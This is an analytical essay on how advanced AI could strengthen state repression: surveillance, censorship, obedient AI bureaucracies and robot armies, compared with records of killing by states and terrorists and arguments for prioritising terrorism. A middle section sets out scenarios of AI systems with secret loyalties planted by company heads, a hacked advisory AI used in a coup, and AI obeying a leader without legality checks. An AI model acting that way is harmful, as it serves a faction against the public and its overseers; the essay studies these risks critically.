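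The model will make many mistakes, which can leave it nearly useless against terrorists but still effective against dissent. A counter-terrorism unit looking for ten bombers among 50 million adults, with a tool that wrongly flags 1% of people, would have half a million innocent suspects and might never reach the bombers. A ministry that wants people to stop criticising the president loses much less from such errors, because a visit to the wrong person also frightens the neighbours. In a March 2026 IPS News interview about the ASPI report, the interviewee said that this chilling effect may matter as much as direct use, since people who expect surveillance change their behaviour anyway.

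### Propaganda and autonomous force

Governments used to need obedient writers, editors and broadcasters to produce propaganda. A language model can replace some of them and can also answer each citizen's questions individually. ASPI tested how Chinese models handle 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several layers of the systems. IPS News reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, given a photograph of a protest against human rights violations in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, described people holding signs with "incorrect statements" based on "prejudice and lies". This kind of censorship may be harder to notice than a deleted post, because the reader still gets an answer and may look no further.

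It is less clear how much such answers change minds. Davidson, speaking from memory, mentioned a study in which AI comments on a Reddit debating forum were more persuasive than nearly all human comments. But people on that forum have asked strangers to change their minds, and they did not know that AI had written the comments. Citizens who know that a chatbot gives the government's views may discount its answers, as many already discount state television.

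Autonomous armed robots would replace a more important group of people, the soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot. Davidson thinks a US president would find it very hard to get the armed forces' help with a coup, because their members are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robots have only the loyalties their makers give them. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to make sure those instructions are legal. If armies keep that arrangement when robots replace the operators, nobody below the commander will check whether orders are legal.

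Davidson suggested that a ruler might need to control only 10% of robots if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. But robots would have to replace soldiers fully, and as long as human technicians repair and refuel them, those technicians can go on strike. Cost may be a smaller obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them.

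### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could help one person or a small group to seize a state.

AI could give a government a workforce that openly obeys one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and requires them to give priority to his directives, with minimal checks on whether these are legal. Officials resign in protest, but the AI systems take over their work, so the resignations do little to stop him. Forethought does not think AI would be this obedient by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedience, and it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

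AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve one institution while working for someone else. This danger comes mainly from company executives rather than governments. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until an army bought one of them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. Once AI systems do that work, the head of the company no longer needs those people.

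The remaining route is exclusive access to abilities such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier, and each may give only a few people access to its strongest models. Safety rules can narrow access further. Forethought expects developers to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public, while a head of state may be able to demand them on grounds of national security. Exclusive access can also lead to another route, since a president who had it could ask the AI how to get obedient systems into the army.

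Forethought calls the danger "alarmingly high", but its case rests on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. It also assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields and can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. The systems of April 2025 were far from capable of this. Models have improved a great deal since, but the obedient bureaucracy is still much closer than the robot army, because most bureaucratic work is reading and writing.

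### Sudden coups and gradual erosion

In a sudden coup, soldiers or other armed groups take power within hours or days. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies. According to Singh, the plotters have to convince everybody that they have already won, so they often begin by capturing the radio station. Forethought describes an AI version in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the rest of the armed forces support the coup.

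Gradual erosion starts with a leader who holds office legally, usually after winning an election. The leader appoints loyalists to the courts, weakens the legislature and changes the law to give the executive more power. It can be hard to say exactly when such a country stopped being a democracy. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was regarded by most observers as authoritarian by 2020. He also mentions Hungary as a recent case of backsliding.

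AI could help a leader erode democracy well before it could replace an army. It can do the work of selective enforcement and replace officials in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission. Forethought also describes an economic risk. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its leaders would likewise have less need to keep the public prosperous.

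Many of these steps might be legal, and most would look like ordinary administration. A soldier ordered to surround parliament knows something is wrong, but a model could draft 500 tax audits and an official could approve them without either detecting anything unusual. Erosion therefore seems the more pressing danger in established democracies, where the armed forces are likely to resist a sudden coup but elected leaders have shown they can weaken the checks on their power.

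### Reasons for doubt

Institutions can adapt. Courts can exclude evidence from unlawful surveillance, legislatures can ban certain uses, and armies are usually cautious with weapons they do not fully trust. Forethought itself expects close scrutiny of military AI. But adaptation takes time, and in a war or another emergency the scrutiny may be brief. Adaptation also depends on independent courts and legislatures, which a leader who wants to erode democracy attacks first.

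AI helps citizens as well. Beraja and colleagues cite research from many countries showing that social media and other communications technology have strengthened protest movements. A lawyer could use a model to draft appeals for a hundred detainees, and a small newspaper could use one to search leaked government files. The benefits are unequal, however, because citizens cannot order a telephone company to hand over everybody's messages. Citizens also need access to AI, and Davidson worries that leaders may keep the best systems for themselves and deny them to their opponents.

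Another doubt is whether controlling software is enough to control a country. Workers still have to run the power stations, drive the lorries and bring in the harvest, and the officers in Ghana found that they could not govern without such people. Davidson replied that sufficiently powerful AI could replace these workers too. If so, the objection holds only until machines can do most physical work.

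Davidson expected models to become skilled at strategic planning later than at mathematics and programming. His reason was that models can practise mathematics and programming with automatic feedback, but politics offers no such quick test of whether a plan worked.

A ruler also has to trust the AI. Engineers cannot yet guarantee that a model will do what its owner intends, and Davidson agreed that a president who knew his systems were unreliable would be unwise to put them in charge of an army. This would deter a careful ruler, but one who wrongly believed the systems were loyal might go ahead. The country could then lose its checks on power whether or not he kept control.

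### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The 2023 paper *AI-tocracy* tested whether AI strengthens an authoritarian government in practice. Its data end in 2020, so it concerns an older kind of AI than today's language models.

Beraja and colleagues compared news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies to see when local police and other security agencies had bought the technology.

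The researchers first asked whether unrest leads agencies to buy more, and found that it does. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases in the following quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Prefectures with fast-changing economies might see more unrest and more purchases, so the researchers also looked at unrest that local weather had helped to cause. Weather affects whether people protest but has no obvious direct connection with a police department's software budget. The estimated effect was larger in this analysis, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

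The purchases' effect on unrest was harder to measure because the places with the most unrest also buy the most. The researchers looked at weather that normally makes unrest more likely, and tested whether it had less effect where security agencies already owned more facial-recognition technology. Owning one standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half where agencies had also bought cameras. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from local government being more modern in general.

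The study also found that a year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI thus reduced the number of police whose cooperation rulers needed, but departments still needed people who could interpret its results.

Repression also helped the companies. Within two years of a first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for ordinary commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

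The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. The second result was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, and the agencies had chosen how much technology to buy. It is also unclear from the data whether the police arrested organisers or people stayed at home out of fear. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, but their results suggest that facial recognition contributed measurably to it.

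### Documented use in 2025 and 2026

Evidence about governments' recent use of AI varies greatly in strength. Some comes from documents or tests that show what a system does. Some comes from reports that journalists or companies have not fully confirmed, and some shows only that a government has the equipment.

China is the best-documented case. In a December 2025 report for ASPI, Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the country's online censorship. They drew on company filings, procurement documents, job advertisements and their own tests of models. Large technology companies such as Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller ones, which the law obliges to censor their own users. From more than 100 job advertisements, Ryan and colleagues concluded that the system still needs human reviewers for cultural and political judgement, though they expect that need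 to shrink.

ASPI also found that China uses AI in policing, courts and prisons. The central government is pressing courts to use it to recommend judgments and sentences as well as for routine paperwork. Defence lawyers will find such recommendations hard to challenge if they cannot examine how the system reached them. The state is still developing some of the minority-language models and testing others. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the research, but much of the evidence comes from Chinese institutions' own documents.

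There is less evidence about Chinese officials' use of American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned after people apparently linked to Chinese government entities used ChatGPT to help plan surveillance and profile individuals. According to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*, one user drafted a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs' movements, compare them with police records and warn of their travel. Another worked on publicity and plans for a tool to search sites such as X, Facebook and YouTube for political, ethnic or religious content. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports that the work was purportedly for a government client.

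OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used the search tool, and its own models were not used for the monitoring. In these cases, ChatGPT served more as an office assistant that writes proposals. A ban makes such work less convenient, but a ministry can use a Chinese model instead, and the censorship systems that ASPI describes do not depend on American companies.

The evidence from Hong Kong so far is about what AI surveillance can do. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reported in November that the system would monitor crowds, read licence plates and track criminal suspects. These are common police tasks, and whether the system becomes a tool of repression will depend on whom the authorities treat as a suspect.

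OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of banned accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, which it calls a content farm. This is evidence that AI was used in propaganda work, but not that the Russian state used ChatGPT on its own citizens.

Elected governments also use these tools on protesters. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using facial recognition built for the border to identify protesters, activists and migrants on American streets. Techdirt is openly hostile to the policy, and its report alone does not establish how often ICE did this or what happened to the people it identified. The case still shows how easily a government can repurpose such a tool, since ICE needed no new technology to use it on protesters.

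Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) cites ICE as one example of authoritarian use of spyware, software that secretly takes data from a phone. Its examples of facial recognition at protests come from Brazil, the United Kingdom, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. The organisation campaigns against surveillance, so the word "authoritarian" is its own judgement, which the governments concerned would dispute.

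*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reported that the Indian government was using AI and other surveillance technology to suppress dissent during a wave of student protests. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) described the Delhi police's plans to expand surveillance with AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial-recognition cameras.

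Indian courts may yet limit police use of facial recognition. In July 2026, Kava and Karunakaran reported in *Explained* on a case before the Delhi High Court that challenges police surveillance of a protest at Jantar Mantar, the city's traditional place for demonstrations. India has no law specifically on facial recognition, so the judges have to rely on general rights such as privacy while the police continue to expand their system.

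## The record of killing by states and by non-state groups

People who fear governments more than terrorists often appeal to history. In the twentieth century, states killed tens of millions of unarmed people, far more than any terrorist group did. In recent data, it is less clear whether states or non-state groups killed more, because the answer depends on the years included, whether a militia counts as a government, and which deaths count as killing.

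### Rummel's estimate for the twentieth century

The best-known figures come from the American political scientist Rudolph Rummel, who used the word "democide" for murder by government. His definition covers the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents, along with deaths in labour camps and in famines that a government deliberately caused or ignored. It excludes soldiers who died in battle. On his website, *20th Century Democide*, Rummel first put the total for 1900 to 1999 at 174 million. He later added 38 million deaths from China's famine of 1958 to 1962, after deciding it was intentional, and raised his estimate for colonial rule by 50 million. Those two revisions account for a third of his new total of 262 million.

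A few regimes did most of the killing. The blog post *The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces Rummel's list by ruler, which attributes over 42 million deaths to Stalin, nearly 38 million to Mao, nearly 21 million to Hitler and over 10 million to Chiang Kai-shek. Together these make up about 111 million deaths, almost two-thirds of the original 174 million.

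Other scholars think Rummel counted too many killings. The genocide researcher Barbara Harff wrote that he almost always leaned towards the highest guesses. Rummel attributed nearly 3.2 million murders to governments in Cambodia between 1967 and 1987. Harff lowered her own estimate for the Khmer Rouge years after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million deaths. But she partly defended Rummel, because killers rarely keep accurate records and he did report ranges.

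In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) found that Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and on highly biased authors. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out. Dulić doubted this would hold when the high and low estimates are far apart. Because no estimate can go below zero, there is a limit to how far one can fall short of the truth, but an invented figure can exceed it by any amount.

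Governments would still rank above terrorists even if the estimates contained very large errors. If Rummel's original total were ten times too high, a much bigger error than the Cambodian figures suggest, governments would still have killed 17.4 million people. Terrorists killed 10,882 people in 2015, the worst year since 2007 according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026). A hundred years at that rate would come to about 1.1 million deaths. Harff counts about five times as many, 5.5 million, killed by Nazi Germany alone for their ethnic, national or religious group.

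Many of these victims were foreigners under occupation or colonial rule. Their deaths fit the definition of government misuse because the victims lived under the killers' authority, but they are weaker evidence of how a government will treat its own voters.

### Deliberate killing of civilians in 2025

In 2025, by contrast, non-state groups caused most of the recorded deaths from "one-sided violence", which means the use of armed force against civilians by a government or an organised group. Uppsala University's *UCDP*, which records deaths in organised violence worldwide, registered about 76,500 such deaths that year, the most since 1994. Governments caused almost 5,900 of them, or about 8%, as Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends*, an overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Most of the others followed the fall of El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region, to the Rapid Support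 Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army.

Not all of the 92% is terrorism, because it includes killings by the RSF, an army that besieged a city for 18 months and began as a force of the Sudanese state. Uppsala classes the RSF as non-state because the *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines the government as whichever party controls the capital. Rummel also counted rebels and warlords who acted as de facto governments, so under his definition the same massacre might well have counted as killing by government.

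A non-state group can also quickly become a government. In 1996 the ADFL, a rebel alliance, killed about 30,000 civilians in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the deadliest year for any non-state group between 1989 and 2014. It captured the capital the following year and became the government.

The number of dead is uncertain too. CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts* reports more than 6,000 deaths in the first three days of the final assault on El Fasher alone. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), ACLED, which monitors conflicts, counts just over 4,200 civilians killed in RSF attacks in the first eleven months of 2025, but warns that this is probably a significant undercount. In Uppsala's data, the worldwide total rose by about 62,000 between 2024 and 2025, which Rustad attributes to Sudan. ACLED also gives governments a larger role. It attributes 59% of civilian deaths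 in 2025 to non-state groups and mobs, and finds that the state share of violence directed at civilians rose from 20% in 2020 to 35%.

### What one-sided violence leaves out

Uppsala's category is deliberately narrow. It excludes civilians who die in crossfire, and it usually treats deaths from the shelling of a besieged city as part of the battle. It therefore leaves out most of the Syrian government's bombing of rebel-held cities. Even careful researchers struggle to decide which deaths belong in the category. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem and identifies artillery and aerial bombardment in cities as especially hard to classify.

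The category also excludes extrajudicial killings in custody, deaths from hunger and disease, and any government or group that kills fewer than 25 civilians in a year. These rules would leave out most of the people who died in Stalin's prisons, labour camps and famines in the 1930s. So the 5,900 deaths that Uppsala attributes to governments in 2025 and the 174 million in Rummel's original total do not measure the same thing, and the small recent figure alone does not show that states have become less violent.

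Governments can also hide killings more easily than most armed groups. Eck and Hultman (2016), in *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors*, warn that journalists report fewer atrocities where the regime persecutes them for doing so. After Tanzania's election in October 2025, security forces violently suppressed protests. AFP's *More than 500 killed in Tanzania poll violence* (2026) reports that a government-appointed commission counted at least 518 dead, while Western diplomats estimated 1,000 to 2,000 and opposition and religious groups spoke of thousands.

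### Totals from 1989 to 2025

Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), which uses Uppsala's data and now runs to 2025, reports 4.2 million deaths in armed conflict since 1989. About 1.3 million of these were from one-sided violence.

Non-state groups committed an estimated 340,000 or so of these 1.3 million killings, and governments the remaining 960,000 or so. Eck and Hultman found that non-state groups killed an average of 6,598 civilians a year from 1989 to 2014, or about 172,000 in all. Non-state groups killed another 70,600 in 2025. For the ten years in between, 10,000 a year is a reasonable guess, since the totals for all perpetrators were just over 5,000 in 2019, almost 7,700 in 2020 and 14,200 in 2024.

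The Rwandan genocide of 1994 accounts for most of the government total. Government troops and paramilitaries killed Tutsi and moderate Hutu civilians for a hundred days, and UCDP's best estimate of the death toll is 759,800.

| One-sided killings | By governments | By non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–2025 | About 960,000 | About 340,000 |
| 1989–2025 without the Rwandan genocide | About 200,000 | About 340,000 |
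| 2025 alone | Almost 5,900 | About 70,600 |

Without Rwanda the order reverses, even if the guess for 2015 to 2024 is double the true figure. Chae (2025), in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, also uses Uppsala's data and gives 976,843 killings by states and 528,995 by rebels up to 2022. The figure for states is close to the estimate here. The figure for rebels is probably too high, because the two together exceed Our World in Data's total by about 200,000, even though that total covers three more years.

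Terrorism in the usual sense kills fewer people than these armed groups do. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025, the lowest toll in its data, which begin in 2007. Uppsala's figure for governments that year is almost the same, but the two counts follow different rules, and the similarity is largely a coincidence because the government figure varies widely from year to year. Pettersson, Davies and colleagues found in *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria* that governments killed just under 900 civilians in one-sided violence in 2019 and over 3,000 in 2020.

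### Why averages mislead

Governments killed an average of about 26,000 civilians a year in one-sided violence between 1989 and 2025, but in most years they killed far fewer, and in 1994 they killed about thirty times the average. *One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War* (Eck and Hultman 2007) found the same pattern in data up to 2004. Rebels were more violent overall, while governments killed relatively few civilians except in the few years with mass killings. Looking only at a typical year would therefore make rebels seem the greater danger and leave out most of the deaths.

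The death tolls of terrorist attacks are similarly uneven. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next-deadliest attack in the database that Clauset and Woodard (2013) used in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They examined whether an attack of that size was an outlier or should have been expected from the pattern of smaller attacks.

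A study of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 excluded the 11 September attack on New York and measured how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. Above ten deaths, the data fit a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power of −1.4. Attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore about 25 times as rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve.

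The fitted curve gives the chance *q* that any one attack kills at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. The chance of at least one such attack among *n* attacks is then:

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With *q* at about 0.000027 and *n* at 13,274, the result is about 30%. Clauset and Woodard repeated the fit on thousands of random resamples of the data and tried other curves, because there were too few very large attacks to show the exact shape of the tail. Their estimates for the whole period ranged from 11% to 35%. An attack on this scale was therefore not very surprising, even though only one had happened.

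The deadliest attacks matter even more among international ones, in which attackers and victims come from different countries. An international attack ten times as deadly is only about 8.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more expected deaths than the one before. An average from past attacks will therefore tend to be too low until a very large one happens.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance, from 2012 to 2021, of another attack as large as the one on New York. They put it at 19–46% if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year, 4–12% if it fell to 400, and 64–94% if it rose to 10,000. Reducing the number of ordinary attacks would therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophic one.

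The method assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as past ones. Clauset and Woodard themselves thought this unlikely to hold in the long term and named technology as one reason. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned it too, along with the assumption that attacks are independent of each other. Chemical and biological attacks are so rare in the data that the estimate mostly describes terrorism with bombs, guns and fire, and it does not measure the chance of an engineered epidemic.

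### Choosing a reference class

Anyone applying these numbers to a particular country has to decide which other countries and periods are similar enough to it to be informative. Statisticians call this group the reference class.

In a stable democracy, terrorists and the government both kill very few people in a typical year. Terrorists killed 57 people in Western countries in 2025, and 1% of the world's terrorism deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. At 57 deaths a year, terrorists would take about 48 years to kill as many people as the September 11 attack killed in New York. Governments of stable democracies hardly ever massacre their own citizens, so on recent deaths alone, terrorism is the larger risk in those countries.

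But some democracies suffer more political violence than others, and *Political violence in democracies* (2025), a review article, finds surprisingly little research on why. Harff gives the example of Sri Lanka, where a democratic government authorised squads in 1989 and 1990 that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. Democracies can also collapse. Germany held free elections in 1932, and Rummel attributed nearly 21 million murders to its government over the next thirteen years. A fair estimate of the risk from today's democracies must include killings by governments of countries where democracy collapsed. Including them raises the estimate by an amount that depends on how likely such a collapse is.

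In an autocracy, the state is usually the greater danger, but autocracies differ greatly in how much they kill. Tanzania's government has repeatedly killed opposition supporters around elections. In 2001 the killings were first numerous enough for UCDP to record them in *Government of Tanzania*. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet Harff notes that its executions number only in the hundreds. Other conditions are more informative than autocracy alone. Harff finds mass killing more likely where a regime has an ideology that excludes part of the population or relies on an ethnic minority for support, and research she cites also links mass killing to abrupt changes of power.

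In a collapsing state, militias and rebels often kill more civilians than the government does, and it may be unclear who the government is. Violence by one side also drives people to join the other. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that 71% of recruits to violent extremist groups in sub-Saharan Africa named human rights abuses by state security forces as the tipping point for joining. A ruler who represses people in the name of fighting terrorism may therefore cause more terrorism.

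### What past counts can say about a new technology

These counts include no large-scale killing made possible by AI, and AI could change either rate. The record is still useful, but more for judging governments than terrorists. Stalin and Mao already had the means to kill millions, so their crimes show what some governments do when nobody can stop them. Most terrorists have lacked such means, so their low death toll is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a weapon that could kill millions.

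Chae's study of 60 governments and 195 rebel groups in civil conflicts from 1990 to 2011 offers a partial historical analogy for giving a government new powers. Greater military capacity tended to increase the killing of civilians by autocracies and reduce it in democracies. Under either type of regime, it also increased killing where the civilians belonged to an ethnic group shut out of politics. Chae argues that a capable army has less need to harm civilians but more means to do so, and that leaders choose according to how much it would hurt them politically. Armies differ from AI systems, and other differences between these governments may explain part of the result, but the study suggests that the same capability can be much more dangerous in one state than in another.

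Death counts are also a poor measure of life under repression. They leave out prisoners who survive and people who cannot criticise the president, practise a religion or leave the country. Effective repression can even lower the count. If Tanzania's police had identified and detained the main organisers before the election, there might have been no protests or shooting, and Uppsala would have recorded fewer deaths that year.

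## The argument for putting terrorism first

Someone can accept that states have killed far more people than terrorists and still want access rules aimed mainly at terrorists. The argument for this concerns weapons that do not exist yet, so past death counts cannot settle it. It has five premises:

1. AI will make some weapons cheap to build, and these weapons will be offence-dominant.
2. If enough people can build such a weapon, someone will use it.
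3. Prevention therefore has to come before use, because any later response would come too late.
4. Only a central authority that is stronger than everyone else can prevent use.
5. People can survive a strong state, even a bad one, or eventually correct it.

If all five are true, rules on AI should above all keep dangerous capabilities out of private hands, even when this makes the state more powerful.

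### Hobbes on the cost of a sovereign

The fifth premise is the oldest. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had seen his country fall into civil war, considers the objection that subjects are at the mercy of a ruler's lusts and passions. He replies that the worst any form of government does to people in general is "scarce sensible", or barely noticeable, beside the miseries of civil war or of life without laws. People think otherwise, he says, because self-love acts like a magnifying glass and makes every small payment look like a great grievance.

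Hobbes also expected some restraint from rulers, because they draw their strength from the vigour of their subjects and gain nothing by weakening them. This was plausible when every army and every tax payment came from the subjects, but it would be much less so if AI systems did the work of the soldiers, clerks and taxpayers.

In Hobbes's theory, subjects may not depose or punish the sovereign, who also decides which opinions people may teach and who examines books before publication. Hobbes therefore supports the claim that people can survive a bad state, but not the claim that they can correct it. John Locke later objected that an absolute ruler may be more dangerous than the neighbours he restrains.

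### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known modern source for the other premises is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

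Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have found the method too, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

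Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. In the default condition, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop nearly every serious crime, and no global body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

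Whether a weapon is a black ball depends on how easy it is to make and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

He doubts that reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help much, and suggests that halving it might cut the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%. For a rough calculation, suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the residual. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon, so suppose that the number lies between one and 8,000, with each doubling equally likely. Halving the residual then helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000,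 which has a probability of about 8%. In ordinary terrorism, by contrast, half as many attackers would kill about half as many people.

Bostrom concludes that the only general protection against such weapons is preventive policing, in which states monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In an extreme version, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so states might have to build it in advance and keep it on standby.

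Bostrom also warns that surveillance on this scale could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. Even an unused system would be ready for "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use, but leaves open how well this would work. He says he has barely discussed the disadvantages, so the paper gives only a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh.

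The paper also supports a narrower power than a ministry might use it to claim. Bostrom wants states to be able to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as the destruction of a city. That power does not include hunting for the president's critics. But a neck tag that records someone mixing chemicals also records them complaining about the president, so the limit would have to come from rules on who may see the recordings.

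### Deference in emergencies

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Posner and Vermeule defend a strong executive without assuming any new weapon. They argue that government should have wide latitude to adjust policy and liberties in an emergency, and that judges should not second-guess its security policy. They start from what they call the tradeoff thesis, which a review of the book, also titled *Terror in the Balance*, explains as the claim that a society cannot maximize liberty and security independently of each other. It therefore has to choose a point on the frontier between them, and Posner and Vermeule trust the executive to make that choice.

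Their critics say that frightened executives panic, that an elected majority will make minorities bear the costs, and that each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, a critical review, calls the answers to these points cogent but expects many readers to have "a queasy feeling" afterward. Another critic, the legal scholar Stephen Holmes, argues that an executive bound by rules makes better choices in a crisis than an unconstrained one. In *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, Posner treats this as one of the main criticisms he has to answer.

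A court that followed Posner and Vermeule would probably uphold a presidential order to withdraw an AI model from the public. Their case for deferring to the executive is easiest to accept when the emergency ends and the courts can resume their role. The danger Bostrom describes might never end, because a weapon that is cheap to make remains a threat unless someone finds a defence against it. If judges deferred for as long as the danger lasted, deference to the executive would become normal.

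In *Tyrannophobia*, Posner and Vermeule (2009) wrote that dictatorship has never existed in the United States "or even been likely", and that an irrational fear of it obstructs useful reforms. If they are right, Americans risk little by giving the state more power over AI.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A post on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, combines all five premises. Felix wrote the post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, in two hours and calls it a stress test. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

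Felix expects the cost of training a given level of AI to fall quickly, which would make rules against its spread more invasive and less effective the longer governments wait. He also expects the United States and China to nationalise the first companies that build superintelligence. The two states might then take over the AI supply chain and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Ordinary people could still use AI to invent medicines, but only after the central authority had made sure the AI would not design biological weapons.

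He sees no good alternative. Two states can deter each other by threatening retaliation, but this breaks down as more actors get the weapons. Defence would be too expensive, because an attacker can release two pandemics at once while the defender has to prepare for every possible combination.

Felix then argues that most people "might end up ok" even under a few dictators. Superintelligent AI would produce so much that giving everyone an excellent life would take only a tiny share of the rulers' wealth. Most people care about others at least a little, so a few generous rulers would be enough. If the others wanted to get rid of the population, the generous ones could threaten them with the same weapons, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States. He accepts that wealth would be extremely unequal but thinks this matters less than whether the poorest are comfortable. He would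 still prefer guaranteed rights for everyone.

The main reply, from another forum member, is that rulers want other things besides being generous. Many people also want to dominate others, often more than they want to help them. On this view, the comparison with North Korea supports the opposite conclusion. The regime can threaten foreign governments, but its citizens cannot threaten the regime, and it oppresses them horribly.

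According to this reply, ordinary people have rights because they can hurt the powerful. Their economic value does not protect them, since a slave in a diamond mine is valuable too. Peasants gained political influence when they learned to shoot knights, and ordinary people will keep that influence only if they remain dangerous. The commenter considers cheap weapons that favour attack over defence a good thing, as long as a handful of people can use them to harm the strongest powers but not defeat them.

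The point about domination seriously weakens Felix's case, because he needs at least one ruler who is generous and willing to risk catastrophe for people who can offer nothing in return. The historical claim is less convincing. China had gunpowder for about a thousand years before its monarchy fell, and many stable democracies have few privately owned guns. Citizens can also threaten a ruler without killing bystanders, by striking or refusing orders. A pathogen is an especially poor weapon against tyranny, since the ruler would probably get a vaccine first and have the safest place to hide.

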